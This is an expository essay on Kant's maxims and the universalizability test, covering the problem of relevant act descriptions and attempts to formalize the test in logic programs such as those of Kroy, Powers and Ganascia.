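# Maxim description and the universalizability test in Kantian machine ethics

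## What is a maxim, and what does Kant's test do with it?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), a German philosopher, held that morality rests on reason and that whether an action is right depends on the principle behind it, not on its results. He gave morality one supreme principle, the categorical imperative, a command that binds all rational beings whatever they want. Its best-known version, the Formula of Universal Law, concerns maxims, the principles on which people act. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant states that a person should act on a maxim only if they can "at the same time will that it become a universal law". In the universalizability test, one checks whether a maxim meets this condition by imagining a world in which everyone acts on it (the universalized world) and looking for a contradiction.

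Kant's test looks like something a computer could do, and it has attracted people in machine ethics, the field that tries to build programs that can reason about right and wrong. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, argues that the test needs less information than calculating consequences does, since the programmer has to represent only a principle and an imagined world. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, sees a different advantage in the fact that nobody has to list forbidden acts in advance.

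### The parts of a maxim

Kant defines a maxim as the subjective principle for action, meaning the rule a particular person follows, which that person's ignorance or inclinations may shape. A law, by contrast, is a principle on which every rational being ought to act, so a maxim is not yet a moral rule. A maxim also differs from a description of behaviour, because two people can do the same thing on different maxims. In Olson's example, one agent reduces pollution out of duty and another does so for public relations.

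A maxim is usually written with an act, a type of circumstance and an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E". Singh turns this into a triple (C, A, G), read as "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". One such maxim is, when short of cash, to falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get some easy money. Singh defines willing a maxim as adopting it as a standing policy, so that the agent does A whenever C holds.

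A maxim has to include the goal because the test checks whether the agent's reason for acting is sufficient. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) discusses the philosopher Paul Dietrichson's example of a woman who adopts the rule of killing any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard argues that this rule is not a proper maxim because it leaves out why the woman would kill the child. A low birth weight is not by itself recognizable as a reason, so the test has nothing to evaluate.

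There is less agreement about whether a maxim should include the circumstances. Olson's maxims contain only an action and a purpose. Olson accepts that context matters to moral reasoning, but leaves it out because it allows tailoring, which means adding detail to a maxim until a wrong action passes. Singh includes the circumstances and accepts that risk. Without them, however, "lie" and "lie to someone who is lying to you" become the same maxim, unless the programmer can move the difference into the act or the goal.

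### The false promise

In Kant's most fully worked example, a man needs money. He knows that he cannot repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it by a fixed date. He considers making the promise anyway.

In Kant's example, a man adopts the maxim that when he believes himself short of money, he will borrow and promise to repay, though he knows he never will. He then recasts the maxim as a law of nature, under which everyone who is short of money makes such promises, and tries to imagine carrying out his plan in that world. The plan depends on a lender who believes him, but lenders in that world know that such promises are false and, as Kant puts it, would laugh at them as "vain pretense". The maxim fails because the man is trying to conceive of a world in which he gets money by a false promise and no such promise gets anyone money.

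The contradiction arises only when the man wills his maxim and its universal version together. The maxim alone contains no contradiction, since people do make lying promises and the plan is coherent enough to work.

The argument also does not depend on whether he dislikes the universalized world. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, complained that Kant had found no contradiction and had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences if everyone acted immorally. One could still call this a contradiction by stipulating that a rational being is opposed to bad consequences. Korsgaard rejects this move as circular because Kant wants to show that reason leads to morality, so he cannot begin with a definition of reason that already includes morality.

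### Two kinds of contradiction, two kinds of duty

The false promise produces what commentators call a contradiction in conception, because its maxim cannot be thought of as a universal law, or cannot work as one. Other maxims pass this stage but still fail by producing a contradiction in the will, because a rational person could not will a world in which everyone acted on them.

Kant gives two examples of maxims that could be universal laws but that a rational being cannot will as laws. In the first, a comfortable man helps nobody. Kant concedes that the human race could survive under such a law, but the man will sometimes need help himself, and by willing the law he would lose any hope of it. In the second, a man neglects his talents and lives for enjoyment. A world of such people is possible, but Kant holds that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all its faculties.

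Kant's talents argument is weak as he gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has time to develop every talent, and that reason seems to require only a sensible choice among them. It repairs the argument by assuming that everyone wills their own happiness, that happiness requires some developed talents, including other people's, and that whoever wills an end wills the necessary means to it. On those assumptions, nobody can will a world in which no one develops any talent. The repair relies on facts about human life that are not in the maxim, so a machine would need to get them from another source to repeat the argument.

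Kant matches the two contradictions to two kinds of duty. A contradiction in conception reveals a perfect duty, such as the duty never to make false promises, which allows no exception to suit the agent's wishes. A contradiction in the will reveals an imperfect duty, which requires the agent to adopt some end, such as the good of others, but leaves some freedom over when, how and how much to pursue it.

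### Three readings of "contradiction"

Kant never settles what sort of contradiction he means, and Korsgaard suspects he did not notice that there was a choice to make. She distinguishes three readings in the literature.

On the logical reading, the action is inconceivable in a world where everyone acts on the maxim. If everyone in need made false promises, the practice of promising to repay would die out, so the man could not make such a promise.

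The teleological reading relies on natural purposes. For example, if the purpose of promising is to create trust and cooperation, universal false promising would leave it unable to serve that purpose. This reading fits Kant's argument against suicide, in which self-love, whose function is to further life, would destroy it. Korsgaard objects that the agent need not care about the natural purpose. A man who wants to die can consistently will that the instinct of self-preservation and its purpose both disappear.

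Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if its act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone used that act for that goal. The false promise fails because it would no longer get the promiser money, whether or not promises still existed. Her main argument comes from Kant's account of ordinary means-end reasoning. For Kant, willing an end means seeing oneself as bringing it about, which includes willing the available means. The false promiser starts from the thought "if you want ready cash, make a false promise", but by willing the universalized world he wills that this thought be false. He therefore wills both his end and its frustration. The contradiction lies in his will, although it arises from a fact about which means work.

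The practical reading also answers two old objections. Hegel argued that a world without deposits or property contains no contradiction, so Kant must have assumed that such institutions are good. Korsgaard replies that Kant needs no such assumption, because the cheat plans to use the institution and therefore wants it to exist. F. H. Bradley argued that the test condemns charity, since if everyone helped the poor there would be no poor to help. But the goal of the maxim is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty would achieve that goal.

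### Why killing decides the matter for programmers

The three readings give the same verdict on broken promises, for slightly different reasons, but they differ on what Korsgaard calls natural actions. Promising is a conventional action, which is possible only while people keep up the practice. Killing is a natural action, which depends only on the laws of nature and would remain possible however common it became.

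Suppose a mother kills a child that cries at night, in order to get more sleep. A world in which every such mother does this is horrible but conceivable, so on the logical reading her maxim involves no contradiction in conception. Dietrichson responded that such cases can be ruled out by the contradiction in the will. But a contradiction in the will yields an imperfect duty. For example, a person who must not have a policy of never helping may still sometimes not help. The philosopher Barbara Herman pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a person who must not have a policy of killing for convenience might still be permitted to kill sometimes.

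The practical reading seems to offer a solution. Korsgaard imagines a job applicant who considers murdering a better-placed rival. If everyone acted this way, it would not frustrate the applicant's goal if that goal were only the rival's death, but it would if the goal were to have the job. Anyone else who wanted the job would murder the applicant, who must be alive to hold it. Korsgaard argues that to want something is to want to keep it securely, which universal violence makes impossible. She adds that murder could hardly be the standard way of getting hired anyway, since employers would start to conceal who the candidates were.

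Singh and Olson both chose the practical reading, and both cite cases of killing as a reason. Singh applies it to the sleepless mother. She wills to be alive and sleeping, yet if all mothers killed loud children, her own mother might have killed her in infancy. This argument is weaker than Korsgaard's, since a practice of killing babies does not threaten a woman who has already grown up. Olson formalizes the job murder and adds secure possession of the job to the murderer's goal, and the contradiction follows from that addition.

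Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, doubts that secure possession is always part of a murderer's purpose, and Korsgaard admits that her solution is incomplete. Someone who kills for revenge, or who commits suicide to escape misery, wants one immediate result and gets it no matter how many others do the same.

Kleingeld has a simpler answer to Herman. Kant's formula tells people to act *only* on maxims that they can will as laws, so it rules out every maxim that fails, whether the contradiction is in conception or in the will. Imperfect duties leave people free only in how they carry out a good maxim. A medical student whose principle is to help others does nothing wrong if she spends a week alone revising for exams and helps nobody; she would still stop for an injured hiker. Her brother, whose principle is never to help, acts wrongly whenever he acts on it. If this is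 right, and it does seem to follow from the wording, nobody has to adopt the practical reading because of killing. A programmer may still prefer that reading because it uses one sense of contradiction throughout, the failure of a goal. In a contradiction in conception, the maxim's own goal fails. In a contradiction in the will, the goal that fails is one every rational agent must have, such as being able to pursue ends at all.

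Some computer scientists have not fully adopted Korsgaard's practical reading. *Case Study* (2020), a paper on ethics in language technology, counts an action as ethical if a world where everyone does it for the same reasons is conceivable, which is the language of the logical reading. It counts an action as unethical if such a world contradicts the agent's reasons, which is closer to the practical reading. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) is closer still, arguing that a liar's reasons would no longer justify lying if everyone with those reasons lied.

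Singh overstates the agreement among philosophers in calling Korsgaard's reading canonical and the debate close to settled. Kleingeld's *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (2017) proposed a rival reading based on the words "at the same time", in which one must be able to will the maxim as one's own principle and as a universal law simultaneously. She was still defending and developing this reading in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation* (2023).

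### The Formula of Humanity

The Formula of Humanity, Kant's other widely used version of the categorical imperative, does not require an imagined world. It commands us never to treat a person, ourselves included, merely as a means, but always also as an end. The word "merely" allows some uses of people as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of transport but does no wrong, provided that the driver could agree to the arrangement, for instance because the passenger pays the price they settled on. Korsgaard thinks this version has no difficulty with the revenge killings she discusses, which are hard cases for the Formula of Universal Law. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) presents a computer implementation of this version too.

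### What a machine would need

Working through the false promise on paper takes a paragraph, much of which is common knowledge about lenders. A computer has to be given that knowledge. To run the test, a program needs a notation for the maxim, background premises about the world, an attempt to derive a contradiction from them, and a verdict.

Olson's version of the case shows how much the background premises have to carry. Karli wants money to travel and thinks of making a false promise to her friend Jan. Before anything follows, Olson has to supply three facts:

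- somebody else also wants travel money;
- a promise to repay brings in money only if the person who hears it believes it;
- people believe such promises only if nobody in their world makes false ones.

None of these is a moral claim. Without them, though, the program has no reason to think that universal lying would hurt Karli's plan.

Statements like these need quantifiers, the logician's symbols for "every" and "there is at least one". The universal law of Karli's maxim is that for every agent who wills to have travel money, there is some agent to whom the first makes a false promise. The order of the quantifiers matters. If "there is some agent" came first, the sentence would mean that every agent who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to the same agent. Standard logic has no symbol for "most", which is why Olson's third premise is so severe. Real lenders keep lending even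 though some borrowers cheat, and Olson lists quantifiers for "few" and "most" as future work.

Ordinary logic deals with what is the case, so a program needs a deontic operator to express a verdict. This is a symbol that marks something as obligatory, permissible or impermissible. Olson starts with "permissible" and defines the others from it. An action is impermissible if it is not permissible, and obligatory if not doing it is impermissible. Singh uses a two-place operator, O{A|B}, which means that A is obligatory in context B. It can express that a person ought to repay, given that they have borrowed, without implying anything about people who have not borrowed. Olson applies the operators to an action together with its purpose, so cutting a patient in surgery and cutting a victim in an attack can receive different verdicts.

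A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs or checks them, can do the derivation. The user enters definitions and premises, and the prover searches for a series of steps, each allowed by a fixed rule of logic, that ends in the sentence the user wants to prove. Singh uses a prover named Isabelle and adds the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom, a premise accepted without proof. Isabelle can then list the facts used in each proof, so a person who dislikes a verdict can see which premise to dispute. The prover guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the proof will still succeed if a premise about lenders is false.

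Neither Singh's program nor Olson's logic produces the maxim. Olson takes its formulation for granted, and Singh leaves to future work the component that would turn a real situation into a circumstance, an act and a goal. Someone therefore has to word the maxim first. This raises what Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, calls a notorious problem: one action has many true descriptions, and each could supply a different maxim.

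## Why does the verdict depend on how the action is described?

*Modern Moral Philosophy* (Anscombe, 1958) contains the best-known statement of the problem. Anscombe wrote that Kant's convictions about lying were so strict that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything but just a lie, for instance as a lie told in particular circumstances. She concluded that his rule about universalizing maxims is "useless" until someone specifies which descriptions of an action are relevant to its maxim.

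Elsewhere in the paper, Anscombe describes a grocer who has potatoes carted to a house and leaves them there. Given the ordinary practice of buying and selling, he has thereby supplied the householder with potatoes, and the householder owes him money. All these descriptions are true and none of them is a dishonest choice, which helps to explain why the problem is more than a quibble about words. Anscombe adds that exceptional circumstances can always prevent one description from implying the next, and that nobody can provide for all of them in advance. If so, her own demand may be very hard to meet, because a stipulation that a lie counts as a lie except in certain kinds of circumstances would need a list of exceptions with no natural end.

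### An exact statement

Onora O'Neill gave the problem its usual name and its most careful formulation in *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2013), a chapter of a book first published in 1975. She starts from the fact that universality tests apply to principles, while people want to use them to choose acts. If every act fell under only one principle, testing that principle would give the verdict on the act. But an act falls under every principle that combines a true description of the act with a true description of the agent. Ten true descriptions of each give a hundred principles, and there are indefinitely many of each.

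Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let T be Kant's test, which takes a maxim and returns "pass" or "fail", and let M(a) be the set of all maxims that fit an action a. T applies to the members of M(a), and not to a itself. There are two straightforward ways to get from T to a verdict on a:

- T returns the same result for every maxim in M(a), in which case it does not matter which one we test.
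- A selection rule s picks one maxim, s(a), from M(a), and the verdict on a is T(s(a)).

O'Neill thinks that different maxims for the same action will yield the same verdict only in unusual cases. The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on the rule for selecting a maxim, and T does not contain such a rule.

Berker (2007), in *The Particular and the General*, explains why we cannot test an action without describing it. A particular action, such as this man asking this lender for this sum, happens only once. To imagine a world in which everyone does the same, we need a type of act that others can perform, in a type of circumstance they can be in, for a type of goal they can have. Each particular act, circumstance and goal belongs to many types, so someone has to choose one type for each.

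Finding a selection rule that a Kantian could defend is harder than inventing one that a computer could probably follow, such as "take the shortest true description in English." Berker requires that the rule not make an ad hoc choice for each case, and that its verdicts be defensible, though they may sometimes contradict our intuitions. The rule also must not rely on a separate standard of what matters morally, because the test itself ought to supply that standard.

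Kant writes as though each action had one maxim, and some of his readers have agreed. In 1967, Jeffrie Murphy argued that once we leave out the agent's motive, a maxim simply records what the agent did, and that there can be only one such record. Milkman (1979), in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, replies that there can still be more than one. Someone whose lie gets a friend out of trouble has both lied and helped a friend, and each description records what the person did without mentioning why.

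### Three ways for the wording to go wrong

The failure that critics of Kant usually mention is tailoring, which means describing a maxim narrowly enough that it passes the test. Berker imagines a listener who wants an album but is too stingy to pay for it. Suppose the maxim is to download a pirated copy of any album one wants but does not feel like buying. If everyone did this, Berker assumes, the music industry would collapse and there would be no album to download, so the maxim fails. Now suppose the maxim covers only this album. The industry would survive losing the sales of one record and the download would still work, so the maxim passes. A maxim about albums of one genre also passes, although the listener does the same thing in all three cases.

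Maxims sometimes need to include circumstances, which Olson's leave out, because a circumstance can be what makes an act right. Anscombe complained that Kant allowed too few of them. But any added condition, relevant or not, shrinks the group of people who act on the maxim in the universalized world, and a small enough group does no damage. O'Neill and Barbara Herman have both replied that irrelevant conditions are not part of the agent's real intention.

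In other cases a harmless act fails because its maxim is too crude. Two standard examples come from the philosopher Marcus George Singer. If everyone became a food producer, other essential work would stop. If everyone went to Joe's restaurant at six o'clock, hardly anyone would eat. Singer was worried about bad consequences, but the examples are also a problem for the practical reading of Kant's test. If a woman takes up farming to earn a living, her goal fails in a world where everyone does the same, because nobody needs to buy her crops. Similarly, someone who goes to Joe's at six for dinner would not get it if everyone else went then too.

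The farmer's and the diner's maxims both lack the condition that makes the plan sensible, and a maxim can lack that condition however much other detail it contains. The farmer's maxim can be called too general, since it needs a condition such as "while there are enough people in other trades". But the diner's maxim, "Eat at Joe's at six", is already quite specific, and it could be rescued either by adding detail ("if there is a free table") or by removing some ("eat somewhere convenient").

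A redescription can change the verdict without being too detailed or too vague. Milkman imagines a man who plays his trumpet very loudly from three until five in the morning and keeps his neighbours awake. He is developing his musical ability, which Kant would encourage, and under that description he seems to do nothing wrong. But he is also disturbing the peace. The first description leaves out the neighbours, yet it contains no odd detail, such as a birthday or album title, that might make a reader suspicious. A checker who saw only the maxim could flag a strangely narrow condition but could not identify affected people whom the maxim leaves out.

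### A lending example

An invented example of a false promise shows how tailoring works. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for loans in a certain year and each promises to repay. Lenders tolerate some fraud but stop trusting promises once more than 50 in 1,000 are false. Of the borrowers, 300 need money. One of these 300 plans to make a false promise, and he happens to turn forty on the day he asks for his loan.

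Suppose first that his maxim is "When I need money, I will make a false promise in order to get it." In the universalized world, all 300 needy borrowers do this. That is more than 50, so lenders stop believing promises, the man gets no money, and the maxim fails on the practical reading.

Suppose instead that his maxim is "When I need money on my fortieth birthday, I will make a false promise to get it." Even if all 300 needy borrowers turned forty that year and asked for their loans on random days, we would expect only about 0.8 borrowers (300/365) to ask on their birthday. With a normal mix of ages, the figure would be far lower. Lenders would not notice, so the man would get his money. Such a rare practice would not threaten anything that every rational agent must want, so the maxim also avoids a contradiction in the will.

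Both maxims fit the same man making the same promise to the same lender. He does not need anything as exotic as a fortieth birthday, either. A maxim passes if it covers no more than 50 borrowers, so any condition that at most one in six of the 300 meet will do. If birthdays fall evenly over the months, the results are:

| Condition added to "when I need money" | False promises per 1,000 | Result |
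|---|---|---|
| none | 300 | fails |
| "and I was born between January and March" | 75 | fails |
| "and I was born in January" | 25 | passes |
| "and it is my fortieth birthday" | fewer than 1 | passes |

If the January maxim is acceptable, so are the corresponding maxims for the other eleven months. Each covers 25 borrowers and passes, because its universalized world contains only the false promises made on that maxim. But if all twelve groups acted on their maxims, there would be 12 × 25 = 300 false promises and no more loans. Each borrower is relying on the others not to do what he does, which is what Kant wanted the test to expose. Permitting every action that has at least one passing maxim would fail for the same reason, since every borrower was born in some month and so has a maxim that passes.

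The threshold of 50 is a background premise, and a lower threshold makes tailoring harder. Olson's premise that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones amounts to a threshold of zero. Under that premise, the January maxim fails, and so does the birthday maxim if even one other person acts on it. To pass the test, the borrower would need a description that fits nobody else.

### Two quick repairs

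Banning proper names from maxims solves only part of the problem. Timmons describes the reasoning behind the ban: an action of his is not right or wrong because Mark Timmons performed it, so his name has no place in the description. The ban excludes the maxim about a single album, since an album's title is a name. But the maxims about a genre and about fortieth birthdays contain no names and still pass. General words can even single out one person. If only one left-handed borrower has three sisters and a scar on her chin, a maxim about such borrowers applies to her alone, just as a maxim with her name in it would. The ban also doesn't affect the trumpet player's maxim, which never contained a name. Timmons accepts restrictions of this kind but thinks they do not go very far.

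The other quick repair is to demand the most general description, which would remove birthdays and genres along with names. The philosopher W. D. Ross illustrated the difficulty with Kant's claim that one may not lie even to a would-be murderer who asks where his victim is. Ross pointed out that the lie belongs to a series of wider and wider classes: lies told to murderous people, lies, and statements. He complained that Kant had arbitrarily picked the middle one.

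If we take the demand literally, we have to describe the action by the widest class it belongs to. A lie then counts as making a statement, which is harmless, so the lie to the murderer passes, but so does every other lie. If we include goals, the maxim might become one of Berker's examples, "I will do what it takes to get what I want." Buying bread and robbing a bank both fit that maxim, so they would get the same verdict. If we use narrower classes, the ordinary words for kinds of act, the demand forbids too much. The lie that protects the victim is forbidden when described as "lie", and farming is forbidden when described as "produce food".

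A further problem, which Berker considers the main one, is that descriptions of an action can overlap. People often picture them as lying on a single line from narrow to broad, but "download a pirated copy of this album from some server" and "download a pirated copy of some album from this server" are about equally general, and neither contains the other. Milkman makes the same objection to Ross using a lie that helps a friend, since "telling a lie" is no more or less abstract than "helping a friend". Choosing a level of generality therefore still leaves several maxims, which may not get the same verdict.

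Testing the act with every detail included does not work either. Ross considered this approach, but saw that we would then have to ask whether someone else in exactly the same situation should tell exactly the same lie, which is as hard to answer as the original question. In the lending example, a complete description would cover only one borrower, so every false promise would pass.

### Other universality tests, and a theory that may escape

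The problem also arises for tests that don't use Kant's idea of a contradiction. Under Singer's test, from his *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), nobody has the right to do something if the consequences of everyone's doing it would be disastrous. To apply this test, we still have to choose a description of the action.

Singer knew this and tried to exclude the counterexamples. He said his argument does not apply when it is invertible, meaning that it would be bad if everyone did the act and also bad if nobody did. This rules out the food production case. He said it also does not apply when the description includes an arbitrary time, place or person, so that one could repeat the argument for every other time, place or person. This rules out the case of dinner at Joe's. Milkman objects that Singer has no independent account of when a description is too general or a detail arbitrary, so in practice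 he applies these labels to whichever descriptions produce counterexamples. Singer also treated lying to save a life and lying for one's own convenience as different kinds of act, and allowed only the first. Milkman asks how this applies to a lie that does both, and why Singer does not also separate lies that save young lives from lies that save old ones.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case like it in the relevant respects. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”*, argues that Kant confused this requirement with his own. Kant's formula concerns one imagined world in which everyone acts on the maxim, while Hare's requirement covers every possible case in which someone meets the conditions, however many or few people meet them in any one world. Under Hare's requirement, the rarity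 of fortieth birthdays no longer helps the birthday borrower, because he has to approve of every such promise, including one made to him when he is the lender.

Hare's version therefore prevents people from passing the test by describing an action so narrowly that it rarely occurs, which seems a real advantage. But it does not determine which judgment to universalize. Milkman describes a student whose best friend has obtained a copy of an important exam and will be terribly hurt if the student does not use it. The student could judge "I ought not to insult my friend" or "I ought not to cheat". He might be willing to universalize either, but he cannot act on both. In a passage that Timmons quotes, Hare writes that when we decide which features are morally relevant, "we are already in the moral business", and he did not claim that relevance could be settled beforehand from a morally neutral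 position.

Singer also admitted that the same act can belong to both a kind that is generally right and a kind that is generally wrong, but said that if this counted against his test, it would count against any moral criterion. Act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if its total consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative, looks like a counterexample. David Lyons, in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), held that "the simple utility of an act is not description-relative". An act utilitarian adds up the trumpet player's enjoyment, his progress and the neighbours' lost sleep, and the total is the same whether we call his playing practice or a nuisance.

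A utilitarian does not have to choose between competing descriptions of an act, because the effects of whatever each one mentions are added together. Milkman gives the case of a revolutionary who kills a president and says that he has saved the country for democracy. If the killing leads to reform, it is both a murder and an advance for democracy, and the utilitarian weighs the effects of both. The utilitarian still needs a theory of which effects are good and a great deal of knowledge about what the effects will be, and it may be unclear how far into the future to look, but these difficulties are different from having two verdicts on one act.

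Only the simple version of utilitarianism has this advantage. Anscombe makes the same objection to Mill as to Kant, because Mill wanted people to follow general principles, such as those against murder and theft, whenever only one applied. She argues that almost any action that falls under one such principle can fall under several. According to Timmons, every moral theory has to say which features make an act right or wrong, but only a theory that judges acts by their descriptions also has to choose the description.

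Kantians cannot simply adopt the utilitarian answer. Lyons argued that for a utilitarian the relevant features of an act are those that have effects, and that this follows from the principle of utility itself. O'Neill rejected this solution because only people who already accept a utilitarian principle can use it.

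## Can the test be run as a consistency check on rules?

Logic defines contradiction exactly, so Kant's test seems to suit a simple program. A programmer would write the maxim as a rule and add the assumption that everyone follows it, and the program would check whether the result is consistent. Between 1976 and 2007, Moshe Kroy, Thomas Powers and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia each proposed a version of this, though only Ganascia ran one on a computer.

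### Kroy's rule about permission

In 1976, the philosopher Kroy published a partial formalization of the categorical imperative in *Kant-Studien*, covering both the Formula of Universal Law and the Formula of Humanity. As Olson notes, Kroy used the possible-world semantics of the logician Jaakko Hintikka, which compares the actual world with alternative worlds in which everyone does what they ought to do. An act is obligatory if people do it in all of those alternative worlds, and permissible if they do it in at least one.

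The core of Kroy's version, as Singh states it, is that what is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. If P(A(x)) means "x may do A", then whenever P(A(x)) is true of one person, it is true of all, so if one person may not do A, nobody may. A borrower who thinks that other people may not lie to him for money must therefore conclude that he may not lie to them for money.

Olson objects that this captures the Golden Rule instead of Kant's test. Under the Golden Rule, people ask whether they would want others to act as they do, whereas the result of Kant's test does not depend on what they would like. The objection looks right, because Kroy's rule contains nothing about what would happen to lending if everyone used the permission. A borrower who is happy for everyone to lie satisfies the rule, as does one who thinks that nobody may lie. The rule extends a verdict from one person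 to everyone else, but the first verdict has to come from somewhere else. This is probably why Singh's implementation of the rule could not prohibit false promises or killing.

### Bare consistency

Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggests that on one reading of Kant, a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by a simple consistency test on their maxims. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers 2006, reprinted 2011) considers three views of how the categorical imperative works, which Powers calls mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency. Powers asks only whether a machine could produce a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and adds that many humans may do no better.

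On the mere consistency view, the machine deduces what to do directly from facts. It needs a maxim in logical notation and a list of facts. In outline, it universalizes the maxim and searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, the action is forbidden. If it finds one when it universalizes the maxim of not doing the action, the action is obligatory. If it finds neither contradiction, the action is permissible.

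Powers worried that such a test might be vacuous because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. An invented example is the maxim "When I have borrowed a library book that I like, I will keep it, so that I always have it to read." In the universal version, every borrower keeps every book they like. This may be bad for the library, but it is consistent, so the test would allow it. The test would forbid a maxim such as "I will keep the book and also return it", but people can reject that maxim without a moral test.

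Powers proposed strengthening the test with subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. Suppose that Ann has borrowed the library's only copy of a novel and likes it, and that the last person to borrow it, Bo, liked it too. The programmer adds the rule that the library can lend the copy only if the last borrower returned it. The program can now derive a contradiction:

1. Bo borrowed the novel and liked it, so under the universalized maxim he kept it.
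2. Since Bo did not return it, the library could not lend it to Ann.
3. But Ann has borrowed it.

The maxim fails, as it should. But if we remove Bo from the story and make Ann the first borrower, step 1 and the contradiction both disappear. The program then permits Ann to keep the novel, although it can hardly matter morally whether somebody else read it first.

The programmer might respond with a blunter rule, that borrowers must return what they borrow. This forbids Ann's plan whether or not Bo exists, but it also makes universalization pointless, because her plan breaks the rule no matter what anyone else does. A broader rule that is factual rather than moral would be better, such as that libraries lend books only while most borrowers return them. But the programmer would have picked it after seeing that the narrower one gave the wrong answer. In each version the verdict depends on what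 the programmer added, and the consistency check contributes little.

Adding more buttressing rules also brings the risk that two of them will contradict each other. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every sentence, so the program would then find a contradiction whatever maxim it tested, and would forbid every maxim.

### Rules with exceptions

The rule about the library's only copy has exceptions, since a librarian might buy a replacement. Classical logic handles exceptions badly because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion that already followed. Ordinary reasoning is non-monotonic, so we can conclude that Ann could not have borrowed the novel and then withdraw that conclusion when we learn that the librarian bought a replacement.

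Powers's commonsense view gives the machine defeasible rules, which hold unless something overrides them. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, identify the formalism as Raymond Reiter's default logic. A default has the form "if p is true, and it is consistent to assume q, conclude r." In the library case, a default might be "if the last borrower kept the novel, and it is consistent to assume that nobody replaced it, conclude that the library could not lend it." A program with this rule forbids Ann's maxim until someone adds the fact that Bo's copy was replaced, and then permits it. The logic works as intended, but this fact should not have changed the moral verdict.

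Defaults can also express the conditions that defeat a maxim. A maxim of returning borrowed things might not apply when the owner has become violent and wants his axe back. This partly answers Anscombe's point that nobody can provide for every exception in advance, since the program can apply the rule without first ruling out every exception. But someone still has to specify what counts as an exception, and including the owner's violence but not his birthday requires a view about which facts are morally relevant.

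Defaults can also conflict. One may support returning the axe and another keeping it from a dangerous man. Default logic can then produce two sets of conclusions, each consistent, with no reason to prefer either. The programmer can rank the defaults, but the ranking is another moral judgment that the programmer has given the machine.

### Coherence with maxims already held

On the coherency view, the machine tests a new maxim against the maxims it already holds. Powers compares this to belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change their beliefs when new information conflicts with them. If Ann believes the library is open on Sundays and then finds it locked one Sunday, she has to give up at least one belief. Under theories of belief revision, she usually keeps her most entrenched beliefs and drops the others.

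A machine built this way needs a set of maxims and a procedure for updating it. Dyoub and colleagues report that it is unclear how the update could work. Suppose, for example, that Ann already holds the maxim of returning what she borrows and now considers keeping the library books she likes. Logic shows that she cannot follow both maxims, but it doesn't show which one to drop. A ranking of maxims would settle this, but whoever supplied the ranking would already have done much of the moral reasoning.

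The order in which the machine considers maxims could also affect the result. If it started with no maxims and first considered the maxim of keeping a borrowed book, it would find no conflict and accept it. It might then reject the maxim of returning borrowed things because it conflicted with the first. Coherence is more demanding than consistency, since a maxim must be consistent with many others as well as with itself, but a set of bad maxims can also be coherent.

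Powers implemented none of these designs. In 2018, *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* still described formalizing the Formula of Universal Law as effectively an open problem, although a small program existed by then.

### Ganascia's program

In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) programmed a single case, the dispute between Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant over lying to a murderer. In this version, someone in occupied France is hiding a friend, and the authorities ask where the friend is.

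The program uses answer set programming, in which the programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver finds every minimal set of statements that satisfies them. Each set, called an answer set, describes one possible world. Rules may contain a "not" that means "there is no proof that". A rule such as "trust a person if there is no proof that they are untrustworthy" allows exceptions because it no longer applies once there is such proof.

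Ganascia first tried a procedure based on Aristotle, which chooses the least unjust action. When both lying and murder were entered as bad, the answer sets were split evenly between the lie and the denunciation. To get a decision, the programmer had to add that a lie is better than a murder. Ganascia saw Kant's principle as a way to avoid entering such preferences by hand.

In the Kantian version, a maxim is a statement with three slots, maxim_will(P, G, A), for a person, a goal and an act. The maxim of lying has "I" as the person, answering a question as the goal and telling a lie as the act. The rest of the test, in words, is as follows:

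- whatever maxim "I" adopt for answering questions, everyone adopts;
- nobody trusts a person whose maxim is to lie, and everyone else is trustworthy;
- an ideal world contains at least one trustworthy person;
- the solver discards any answer set that does not describe an ideal world.

Suppose there are three people, "I", Peter and Paul. If "I" adopt lying, all three do, so nobody is trustworthy and the solver discards the result. If "I" adopt truth-telling, everyone is trustworthy and the solver keeps the result. Since "I" have to answer the question, the program outputs that "I" must tell the truth, even though this leads to the friend's murder.

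The rules about trust are buttressing rules in Powers's sense. Universalization alone gives a consistent world of liars, which the program rejects only because Ganascia required an ideal world and defined one by trust. The published listing appears to contain a misprint, because it counts a world as ideal when someone is *not* trustworthy, the opposite of what Ganascia's explanation says. If we follow the listing literally, the solver discards truth-telling and keeps lying. The universalizing rule is the same in both cases, so a single "not" in the background rules reverses the program's verdict.

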